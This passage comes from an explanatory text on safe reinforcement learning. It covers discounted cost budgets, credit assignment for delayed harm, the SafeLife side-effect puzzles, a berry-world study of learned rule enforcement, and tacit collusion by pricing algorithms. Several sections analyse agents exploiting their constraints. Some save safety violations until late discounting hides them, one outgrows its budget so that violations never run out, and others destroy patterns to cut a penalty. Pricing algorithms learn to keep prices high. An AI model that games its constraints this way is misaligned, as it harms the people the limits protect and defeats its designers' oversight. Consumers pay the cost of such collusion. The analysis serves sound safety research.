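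Now suppose the designer sets γ = 0.999, to make the agent look further ahead, and leaves γ_c at 0.99. Violations spread evenly over the episode are worth 63 in discounted reward. Postponed violations are worth 427, because the agent still values late rewards but late violations barely count against the budget. An agent whose γ is higher than γ_c therefore has a strong incentive to save its violations for later. If γ is lower than γ_c, the agent prefers to commit them early.

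The policy also needs information about roughly how much time has passed. An agent that receives the same inputs at step 10 and step 500 can't behave well at one and badly at the other, a limitation that Pardo and colleagues illustrate with their Last Moment problem. In many tasks, part of the state, such as the remaining battery charge or the distance covered, indicates roughly how much time has passed.

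The 230-step policy comes from a calculation, and the robots trained by Ma and colleagues did not behave like it. In two navigation tasks, they took dangerous actions on 6% to 17% of steps, depending on the method, whereas a policy that fully postponed its violations would do so on 77%. Ma and colleagues' own method used 0.99 for both discount factors, so postponing violations gave no advantage. But the violation rates are averages over whole episodes, so they would not reveal a smaller shift of violations towards the end.

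### Limits without discounting

The most direct remedy is to set γ_c to 1, which counts every violation in full. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the policy with 770 violations then exceeds a budget of 100, and the one with 11 stays within it. For tasks that never end, the undiscounted total is usually infinite, so the designer has to limit the average number of violations per step instead.

Wachi and colleagues describe seven common forms of safety constraint, four of which use no discount factor for safety. One limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during the episode. The other three limit the cost at each step, either on average or with certainty. Under a per-step limit, incurring little cost at step 10 doesn't allow the agent to incur more at step 900.

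The limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to handle directly, so most methods replace it with something simpler. One replacement described in the survey limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed this number, so keeping the number below 0.05 keeps the probability below 5%. This guarantee fails when later steps are discounted. If the robot is certain to enter an unsafe state at step 500, and only then, the probability is 100%, but the discounted count at γ_c = 0.99 is about 0.007.

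### A budget that applies from every state

Ma and colleagues keep the discounting but drop the averaging over starting states. An average allows a policy to be dangerous from some starting states if it is safe enough from others. Their constraint requires the expected discounted cost to stay within d from each starting state where some policy can achieve that.

If the limit applied only at the start of an episode, the postponement policy would still pass. But in training, the algorithm draws states from all of the robot's recent experience, including the middle and end of episodes. At step 230, the postponement policy is about to violate the constraint 770 times in a row. The discounted cost from that point is nearly 100, or ten times the budget. More generally, a policy that keeps within the budget from every state it visits can violate the constraint on at most about 10% of steps in the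 long run.

Each state has its own limit and so needs its own multiplier, λ, which a neural network learns to output as a function of the state. λ falls to zero where the policy is comfortably within the budget and settles at a positive value where the budget restricts the policy. It keeps growing where no policy can meet the limit, because the excess never disappears. A very large λ therefore marks a state from which it is too late to comply, such as one where a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. In the navigation tasks, the researchers treated any λ above 2 as infinite.

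They tested the final policies in 100 episodes per task and called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were violations. On PointButton, their method had 3 dangerous episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for CPO and two Lagrangian methods that limit only the average. On CarGoal, it had 8, compared with 47 to 77. The Lagrangian methods averaged close to the 10% limit, so many of their episodes exceeded it.

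The safer method earned a lower return than the other methods, with 17.1 on PointButton, compared with 18.8 to 25.7, and 7.5 on CarGoal, compared with 11.0 to 18.6. Yet the paper includes a theorem that the best policy under per-state limits earns at least as much as the best one under an average limit. It can't earn more when every starting state can meet the budget, because the paper also proves that any policy that meets the limit from each state meets it on average. The average limit therefore leaves at least as many policies to choose from.

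### Why a constrained plan can look wrong halfway through

An agent with exponential discounting keeps to its plan if it has no budget, but adding one can mean that the best plan at the start is no longer the best halfway through, even if everything goes as expected.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross the playground at most once each morning. On half of all mornings, it carries an urgent parcel and crossing is worth 10. On the other half, crossing is worth 1. The operator allows an average of 0.5 crossings per morning. The best plan is to cross on every urgent morning and no others, which earns an average of 5 per morning.

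On an urgent morning, the original plan is to cross, at an expected cost of 1, which is twice the limit. If the operator solves the problem again that morning with the same limit of 0.5, the new solution is to cross half the time. The new solution on an ordinary morning is also to cross half the time, although under the original plan the robot never crosses on ordinary mornings. A robot that follows the new solutions crosses as often as it would under the original plan but earns only 2.75 on average.

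Unlike a person whose preferences reverse because of present bias, the robot has the same preferences throughout. The conflict arises because the original limit applied to the average over all mornings, while the new one applies to each morning alone. Per-state limits have the same effect, which is how they can reduce the return.

Discounted budgets also create a conflict between an agent's earlier and later plans. In a task with no fixed end, the agent with γ = 0.999 and γ_c = 0.99 plans to comply for 230 steps and then violate at every step. If it replans at step 230 with a new budget of 10, the best plan is again to comply for 230 steps first. An agent that replans like this at every step always plans to violate later but never does. Lamont and colleagues' hyperbolic agent put off its plan in the same way, but here the delay happens to produce perfect compliance.

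Most reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Sootla and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what replaces this equation when there is a constraint. A policy that sees only the current state may also be unable to carry out the best plan, since the right action can depend on how much of the budget is left.

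Their solution is to add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ_c

While the remaining budget z is at least zero, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed loss at every step instead. This removes the separate constraint, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation holds again for any finite loss. The best policy depends only on the state and z. As the loss grows, the values approach those of a problem in which the agent must stay within the budget on every run, which is stricter than staying within it on average.

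Because the method changes the environment, it works with any standard training algorithm. A policy trained with one budget can also adapt to others, since the agent observes the budget. The paper reports better results than leading alternatives when meeting the constraint matters most.

A robot that can see its remaining budget can follow its original plan to the end instead of having to start afresh at step 230. This is a problem if the plan was to postpone violations. Dividing by γ_c makes an unused budget grow by about 1% per step, so after 230 steps without a violation, a budget of 10 has grown to 100.9. Each step then adds slightly more to the budget than a violation subtracts, so the robot can violate the constraint at every step without ever running out. Setting γ_c to 1 in an episode of fixed length stops the growth. A budget of 100 then falls by 1 with each violation, and the 101st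 triggers the loss.

### Whether the agent can still reach safety

Discounting distorts a count of violations, but it can preserve the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses discounting to determine which states a robot can still recover from. The designer first identifies a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. Training then produces a recovery policy that steers the robot into this region.

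The recovery policy is rewarded only for reaching the region. If the robot gets there in N steps without a violation, the value of its starting state is βᴺ, where β is the discount factor. If it never arrives, or commits a violation on the way, the value is 0. Since βᴺ is positive for every finite N, a state's best value is positive exactly when a safe recovery from that state is possible, whatever the choice of β. Discounting only makes the policy favour the quickest of the successful routes.

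The proof assumes that an action always has the same result. When results are random, the same value can reflect either a long delay or a low probability. At β = 0.99, a certain recovery in 230 steps and a 10% chance of recovery in one step both have a value of about 0.099. A learned estimate can also fail to distinguish a slow recovery from an impossible one, because a recovery that takes 1,000 steps has a value of only 0.00004.

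At each step, the method predicts where the recovery policy would lead and, if necessary, replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that keeps recovery possible, so the finished robot's safety doesn't depend on the value estimate. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. In another, a quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a loop that rose above it. The method was safe in all 10,000 episodes of each test. A Lagrangian method was safe in 30% of the vehicle episodes and 59% of the quadrotor episodes, while CPO was safe in 64% and 70%, respectively.

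The vehicle's typical distance from its intended path was 0.53 metres, compared with 0.52 for the Lagrangian method, so the added safety barely affected how closely it followed the path. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the robot moves, which the Lagrangian method and CPO don't need. The guarantee also depends on correcting actions. When the researchers removed that step from the trained quadrotor, none of its episodes were safe.

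## Learning from harm that arrives late

A penalty or a cost budget restrains an agent only if the agent learns which of its actions cause the penalty or cost. Learning this is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that it is still hard because most tasks take a long time and feedback tends to come late, with little sign of which actions caused it. Each action also affects a smaller part of the outcome as tasks grow more complex.

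### How a penalty spreads backwards

Many training algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each state and correct it after every step. The correction moves the old estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut in state A, gains 1, and then passes through states B, C and D. A fine of 10 arrives as it leaves D. The estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm replaces each estimate once per morning, as the robot passes through that state:

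| | A (shortcut) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Morning 2 | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Morning 3 | 1 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |
| Morning 4 | −6.29 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

Each morning, the fine lowers the estimated value of a state one step earlier. For the first three mornings, the shortcut's estimated value is still 1, although the robot has been fined every time.

Real algorithms move each estimate only part of the way toward its new target, because a single result may be due to chance. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate for A takes 20 mornings to turn negative. With a fine 30 steps after the shortcut and γ at 0.99, it takes about 250 mornings. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the robot passes through exactly the same states every morning.

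### Why a lower γ steadies learning

An algorithm can avoid this slow spread by waiting until the end of the episode and crediting each action with everything that followed it. The fine then reaches A after one morning. But the total also includes the reward from every later delivery, most of which has nothing to do with the shortcut.

Suppose traffic and other chance events change the reward at every step by about 1 unit (one standard deviation), and the fine of 10 arrives 50 steps after the shortcut. In a long episode, the return then looks like this:

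| γ | Discounted fine | Random variation in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.5 | 22.4 |

At γ = 0.99, the shortcut lowers the return by about 5, net of its gain of 1. The algorithm needs about 16 mornings with the shortcut and 16 without before that difference is twice its standard error. At γ = 0.999, the shortcut lowers the return by 8.5, but the algorithm needs about 55 mornings of each kind because the random variation has tripled. At γ = 0.9, there is little random variation, but discounting also removes almost all of the fine, so with enough data the algorithm estimates that the shortcut raises the return.

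A lower γ can make training settle faster. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show that for several algorithms that learn step by step, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that keeps an algorithm from fitting noise. They found that the benefit depends strongly on the data, including how much of it there is. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes that problems with a large γ are generally harder to solve, but that the best policy for a small γ can do very badly when judged over a longer horizon.

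A separate cost total, as in a CMDP, has the same weakness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a reward critic network estimates later reward and a cost critic network estimates later costs, both with the same γ. Training discourages an action if its estimated cost is above the average for that state.

### SafeLife and the accidental destruction of patterns

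*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of puzzles that tests whether agents avoid damage that nobody told them to avoid. The puzzles are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns 3 points for each new cell in a blue goal square and 1 for each red cell it removes, and it loses the same points if the result is later undone. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect its points. A safe agent leaves these patterns alone, but many of them are fragile, and one careless step can make a whole pattern collapse or spread.

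Some of this damage appears only after the agent has finished. To measure it, Wainwright and Eckersley ran the simulation for another 1,000 steps and compared the result with a copy of the level in which the agent had done nothing. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a later project on the same puzzles, notes that a level's own dynamics can amplify a side effect long after the episode ends. Wainwright and Eckersley used their comparison only for testing. In training, some agents instead lost a fixed amount of reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, and regained it if the cell returned to that state.

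γ was hard to choose. An untrained agent that fills a goal square usually destroys its own work by accident a little later. If it does so after 20 steps, the discounted total reward from that cell is 3 − 3γ²⁰, which is 1.37 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.06 at γ = 0.999. At the higher value, an untrained agent therefore has almost no incentive to build anything. With a much smaller γ, agents avoided immediate losses so strongly that they often got stuck beside their own patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 steps, and found that performance was sensitive to γ, especially early in training.

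A beginning agent with a high γ estimates that building is not worthwhile, which is correct as long as it keeps breaking what it builds. Building becomes worthwhile at any γ once the agent can keep a pattern intact, but an agent that never builds gets no practice at this. A γ of 0.97 keeps the agent building while it learns by giving less weight to its later mistakes. It also gives less than 5% of full weight to any penalty that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it.

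*Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (Wainwright, 2020) announced a public benchmark for these puzzles, hosted by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. The company's *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes the results of training agents on three tasks with a range of penalties.

In the pattern creation task, with γ still at 0.97, agents either earned fairly high reward or caused few side effects, but never both. The benchmark combines task reward, speed and side effects into one score, and every agent scored lower on this task than one that does nothing.

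Pattern removal was easier. Agents did well when the penalty was small, and its exact size in that range made little difference to performance or safety. Above about 0.35, performance collapsed. Side effects fell almost to zero only at still higher penalties, so at intermediate penalties the agents were both bad at the task and unsafe. Raising the penalty gives an agent no new information about which moves cause damage. An agent that can't tell its harmful moves from its harmless ones can reduce the penalty only by doing less, which may be what happened here.

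The 2019 experiments support this explanation, although the benchmark changed in between, so the penalty sizes aren't comparable. In removal levels with randomly growing yellow patterns, agents without a penalty completed 76% of the task. At the two highest penalties, they completed 29% and 1%. The yellow cells changed constantly whatever the agent did, and every change counted against it. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that the seemingly random penalties drowned out the reward. Even at the smallest penalty, agents did a new kind of damage by destroying the yellow patterns to bring the level closer to its starting state.

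In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach an exit. Its route can lead through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon regrow, and the two look much alike at the moment of contact. The researchers varied both the penalty and γ. The penalty affected the score much more than γ, which had only a weak effect, although the researchers had expected a higher γ to help agents find more distant exits. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but these remained substantial, and the agents did not reliably choose the yellow route at any setting.

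One reason may be that the penalty didn't separate the two routes well. A penalty for every departure from the starting state, like the one used in 2019, also counts changes that a yellow pattern would have undergone anyway. Raising γ gives later penalties more weight, but it doesn't stop the agent from being penalized for those changes. In the 2019 version of the task, unpenalized agents reached the exit in 64% of their runs. Even a mild penalty cut this to 7%, with no improvement in safety.

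These agents were small networks, and most had no memory. Later work on SafeLife changed the training signal instead of γ. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* used the side-effect information to train a separate safety agent that can be applied to several tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) trained agents to preserve their ability to achieve an additional, unrelated goal. A move that reduces this ability can incur a penalty immediately, before the resulting damage unfolds.

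### Poisonous berries and punishment by other agents

Another way to deal with late harm is to add an early penalty for the action that causes it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where eight agents at a time gather berries (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022).

Berries come in 24 colours, and each is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent eats one, the poison takes effect, and every berry the agent eats from then on is worth 1 point. Neither the agent nor the others can see that it has been poisoned. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

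Discounting alone would not make the poison worth eating. If an agent eats a berry every ten steps, the poison reduces its reward by 3 points per berry from step 100 onwards. Early in an episode, the discounted loss is about 11 points, compared with a gain of 4. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries, any of which could be the cause. The training algorithm also processed experience in sequences of 100 steps, the same length as the delay, so no sequence could contain both the pink berry and the lower rewards that followed. The agent could learn the connection only through its estimates of future value.

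The agents can also fire a beam at each other. Firing costs 20 points, and a hit costs the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | Berries that are taboo | Result of hitting an agent that broke a taboo |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Not applicable |
| Important rule | Pink | Shooter gains 15, target loses 35 |
| Silly rule | Pink and one harmless colour | Shooter gains 15, target loses 35 |

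When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, but the agent can't see this mark itself. The mark disappears once the agent is hit. An agent that shoots an unmarked agent still loses 20 points.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the pink berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. With either set of rules, time spent poisoned fell quickly. After the initial learning, the groups with rules also earned more points in total than those without, even though each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points.

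The pointless rule helped further, but only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the pointless rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Their explanation is that agents have to learn to punish before others can learn to comply. Punishing a marked agent takes the same aiming skill whatever that agent ate, but agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately. A second taboo leads to more early violations, which give the agents more practice at punishing. Among the 15 groups with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). Among the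 15 groups that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker there.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also varied the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps and the number of berry types from 16 to 28. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to trace, although the benefit didn't rise steadily with either the delay or the number of berry types.

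The punishment comes soon after the agent eats the berry, when few other actions could have caused it. It is also much larger than the natural harm. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 35 points ten steps later is worth about 32, almost three times the 11-point loss from poisoning in the example above. The study had no condition with the 35-point loss 100 steps later, so its results can't separate the effect of timing on the improvement from the effect of size.

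Köster and colleagues also tested what individual agents had learned. They switched off training and put each agent in an otherwise empty room with one berry for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with rules avoided the pink berry even though nobody was there to punish them. Those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry. Agents that are no longer training can therefore keep following a rule that nobody enforces, even one with no purpose. The test doesn't show whether they would keep following it if training continued without punishment.

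The researchers supplied both the list of taboo berries and the reward for punishing violations. The study therefore shows that agents can learn to enforce and obey a useful rule, but not how a group would discover which berry to forbid.

### Newer ways to trace late costs

Recent work tries to identify the action responsible for a delayed signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, notes that slow communication or machinery can make safety violations appear long after the action. It recommends limits on cumulative cost as a natural way to handle these delayed violations, but such limits don't identify which action caused a violation.

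*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses delayed harm for agents that learn from a fixed log. The log's stop signals show that a run went wrong but not which action was at fault. The method trains a model to predict a run's cost from what has happened so far, then assigns each step a cost equal to the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.1 as the robot sets off, 0.8 after it crosses the playground, and 1 when the operator stops it. The method assigns 0.1 to the start, 0.7 to the crossing and 0.2 to the rest, which adds up to the original cost of 1. A separate algorithm then trains the policy on these step-by-step costs.

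The paper states that the original and redistributed costs lead to the same best policy. The two totals are equal if costs are not discounted. With discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its weight, by a factor of about 20 if it moves 300 steps at γ = 0.99. For late harm, that is probably what the designer wants. But a model that predicts harm can still attribute it to the wrong event. If the robot mostly uses the shortcut when it rains, the model may attribute part of the cost to the rain.

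Language models can sometimes work out the cause of harm by reasoning. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested language-model agents on small grid puzzles that had hidden dangers and gave one-bit warnings. In one puzzle, pushing a box into a corner did irreversible damage. Agents that used the warnings found a safe detour and scored 43 on a hidden measure that included the damage. A comparison method that relied on step-by-step reasoning typically scored 35. Agents that learned from reward alone rejected the detour and wrote themselves a rule never to move away from the goal.

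One warning per episode led to the same final results as warnings tied to particular steps, although learning sometimes took an extra round. In another puzzle, the competing routes were only 8 and 12 steps long, so few actions could have caused the harm. The result is weaker evidence for tasks with hundreds of steps between cause and harm.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still calls credit assignment a central challenge in longer conversations. It describes several recent methods that divide an overall result among turns or passages, including one that uses a large language model to judge each turn. Such a judge can replace a late signal with an early one, as the punishing agents did in the berry world. But it has to recognise which turns will do harm later, whereas Köster and colleagues could specify which berry was poisonous.

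## Pricing algorithms: does fear of a price war restrain them?

Köster and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing violations, but competing sellers can punish each other without such a reward. When two shops charge a high price, either can gain by charging slightly less and taking customers from the other. But the other shop will see the lower price and may cut its own, and the price war that follows can cost the first shop more than it gained.

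If the prospect of a price war stops both shops from undercutting, prices stay high and consumers pay more. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, because the sellers never make an agreement. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a study of German petrol stations in which average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. Complying with the rule against undercutting is therefore harmful, and a competition authority would rather see the sellers break it. The case is relevant because, as with the delivery robot, holding back lowers the reward now and the penalty for not holding back comes later.

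### How patient a seller has to be

Suppose each seller earns π_C per period when both charge the high price and π_N when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the high price earns π_D > π_C in that period. Both sellers follow a *trigger strategy*, charging the high price until one of them undercuts and the competitive price forever after.

A seller that keeps to the high price has a return of

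π_C / (1 − γ)

If it undercuts, it earns π_D once and π_N in every later period, for a return of

π_D + γ·π_N / (1 − γ)

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for γ gives the condition

γ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

The numerator is the gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the drop in profit from the period of the undercut to the price war. As with the robot that loses its job, a higher γ gives the loss more weight.

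Most research on pricing algorithms uses one standard market, in which two sellers offer similar products. The fraction of customers who buy from seller 1 depends on both prices:

q₁ = e^((a−p₁)/μ) / (e^((a−p₁)/μ) + e^((a−p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ))

Here a is the quality of the products, μ measures how different they are, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Each unit costs c to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − c)·q₁. The usual values are a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0. Solving the equations with these values gives the following prices and profits:

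| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.338 |
| Undercutting the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.412 |

At the monopoly price, customers pay 31% more than under competition, and the share who buy from either seller falls from 94% to 73%.

With these profits, the threshold is 0.074/0.189, or about 0.39. At γ = 0.35, a permanent price war has a present value of −0.062, which is too small a loss to outweigh the gain of 0.074. At γ = 0.95, the value normally used in training, the loss is 2.18, or 29 times the gain. Even a single period of competition, followed by a return to the monopoly price, deters undercutting whenever γ is above about 0.65. At γ = 0.95, the loss from that short price war is 0.109.

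So two patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price. This doesn't mean that two learning algorithms will find a way to do it.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with *Q-learning*, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. Each seller chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. After each period, the seller partly corrected one entry, as in the delivery-robot example, with γ set to 0.95.

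The sellers chose prices at random at first, then did so steadily less often. In the main experiment, about 14% of choices were still random after 500,000 periods. A run ended once both sellers' best prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit). Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, the sellers averaged between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, with 1,000 runs, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

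High profits alone don't show that the threat of a price war deters undercutting, because the sellers might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore overrode one seller's learned policy for a single period and made it charge the most profitable price given its rival's current price. Both sellers then resumed their learned policies.

The rival responded by cutting its own price. In the runs where both sellers had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival's price dropped to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The price war made the undercut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, lowering the cheating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. Other price cuts gave similar results. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices merely drift back to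 where they were.

The sellers never learned a permanent price war like the one in the trigger strategy. Random exploration would soon have set one off by accident, leaving both stuck with low profits.

### What happened at lower discount factors

A seller with γ = 0 gives no weight to a future price war, so it has no reason to avoid undercutting its rivals. If fear of a price war keeps prices high, lowering γ should bring them down.

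Calvano and colleagues found that it mostly did. As γ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, average profit on their scale fell smoothly from over 80% to 16%. The 16% overstates the collusion, since sellers who rounded the competitive price up to the nearest available one would score about 12%. They put the threshold γ for the trigger strategy at about 0.4, close to the 0.39 calculated above, but profits began to fall well before γ was that low.

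When γ fell below 0.35, profits rose slightly again, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because γ also affects how fast the table changes. An entry for a constant profit π settles near π/(1−γ), so a new profit carries a relative weight of α(1−γ), where α is the learning rate. With α at 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 0.0975 at γ = 0.35, 13 times as large. At lower γ, the sellers therefore forget old experience faster, and random prices disturb their estimates more. Profits also fell when γ was very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

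The experiment therefore changes both how much a future price war counts and how well the algorithms learn. It is still good evidence that later profits matter, because the fall from over 80% to 16% is large and in the predicted direction. But it can't establish the exact γ at which deterrence fails.

### High prices without any punishment

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing algorithms settled on prices well above cost even where deterrence was impossible. Some of the algorithms couldn't remember past prices, so they had no way to punish an undercut, and others cared only about current profit.

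An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak had a similar result. Their algorithms, which chose how much to produce, restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory than when they were far-sighted and could punish.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that Asker and colleagues' sellers had explored badly. Those sellers always chose the price with the highest estimate, but their initial estimates were far too high. Each price they tried turned out worse than expected, so they moved on to another until the estimates matched experience. This method, called optimistic initialization, can work well when an agent learns alone. With two sellers, the profit from a price depends on what the other seller is trying, so a seller may give up on a good price after testing it against an unfavorable one.

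*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compared random exploration with optimistic initialization in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Sellers without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random, but settled much higher with optimistic initialization. When sellers could remember one period, optimistic initialization led to high prices even with γ close to zero. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low γ and rose only as γ increased, until the sellers earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit.

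Calvano and colleagues call high prices *genuine* collusion if reward and punishment sustain them, and *spurious* if the sellers are only missing a chance to earn more. Prices that stay high when γ is near zero must therefore be spurious, while prices that rise with γ may be genuine. The researchers tested this by forcing sellers to undercut, and punishment followed only where prices rose with γ.

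Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explained how spurious collusion can last in a simpler game, where each player either cooperates or defects. Each player updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, and the estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating. The two estimates can then stay almost equal, so the players keep switching between actions instead of settling on defection. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) calls this effect *spontaneous coupling* and cites a proof that it disappears when the algorithms update all their estimates at once. To update them all, a seller has to work out what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge, which requires some knowledge of the market.

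Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that high prices can also become permanent by luck. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and, by chance, all sellers charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. Only that price then has a positive estimate, so the sellers continue to charge it when exploration ends. They haven't learned that undercutting is profitable because they have never tried it. This exact sequence may be very unlikely, but the researchers use it only to prove that high prices have a nonzero chance of becoming permanent. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the sellers happen to try.

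Chica and colleagues also distinguish this *naive* collusion, in which each seller charges a high price whatever the other does, from a trigger strategy. Naive collusion is generally not an equilibrium, since either seller would earn more by undercutting. If both sellers use a trigger strategy and γ is high enough, they are in equilibrium, so neither has a reason to change even after learning what it would earn by undercutting.

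### Does the price war actually deter?

Exploration could explain the high prices of short-sighted sellers, but other critics questioned the evidence of punishment in the original 2020 experiment. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that a forced price *rise* in the same market also led to a price war. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. Calvano and colleagues answered that this is still genuine collusion, because a trigger strategy also punishes any change of price, but they admitted it was puzzling that algorithms would learn such a strategy by trial and error.

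Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel showed that two policies can produce the pattern of a price cut, a response and a return to high prices without being in equilibrium. They argued that a proper test must consider every possible deviation, and carried out such a test for a market with only two prices. With 15 prices, there are far too many policies to check one by one.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched off learning and exploration and examined each pair. This froze each seller's policy, making it part of the other seller's environment, so standard methods could calculate the best possible reply to it.

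The original result held up. After one seller was forced to undercut its rival for one period, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it raised the seller's immediate profit by 0.035 but reduced its discounted profit afterwards by 0.208.

But switching to the best reply to its rival would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already using their best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

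These results are consistent because the forced undercut lasts one period, after which the seller returns to its learned policy, while the best plan can continue differently. Suppose two sellers have settled at 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. One undercuts, and the other drops to 1.54. The second seller's table might also contain an entry, left over from early training, that makes it charge 1.93 for as long as its rival charges 1.66. A seller that raised its price again after the price war would never reach this entry. A plan that took this entry into account could steer prices there and earn 0.412 in every later period.

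Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their runs ended with both sellers using a best reply in the situations they reached, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only a single price change followed by a return to the learned policy. The 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues mentions solving a system of linear equations, which would fit such a check, but it also refers to the sellers' optimal strategies, so the disagreement isn't fully settled.

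Differences in training explain part of the gap. Most of the audited pairs trained for a fixed 2 million periods, with the prices reset every 10,000. The researchers trained five more pairs with Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule:

| Test | 1,024 pairs, fixed training length | Five pairs, trained until stable |
|---|---|---|
| One-period undercut is unprofitable | 92% of pairs | All five pairs |
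| Average gain from the best plan | 17.5% | 10.4% |

Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but longer training seems to shrink the gain without removing it.

The researchers ran the other tests to find out what the sellers were responding to. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have returned to the old level after any disturbance, whether or not a seller had cheated. Pairs with random tables returned only 70% of the time and took almost three times as long, so the small number of situations doesn't fully explain this result.

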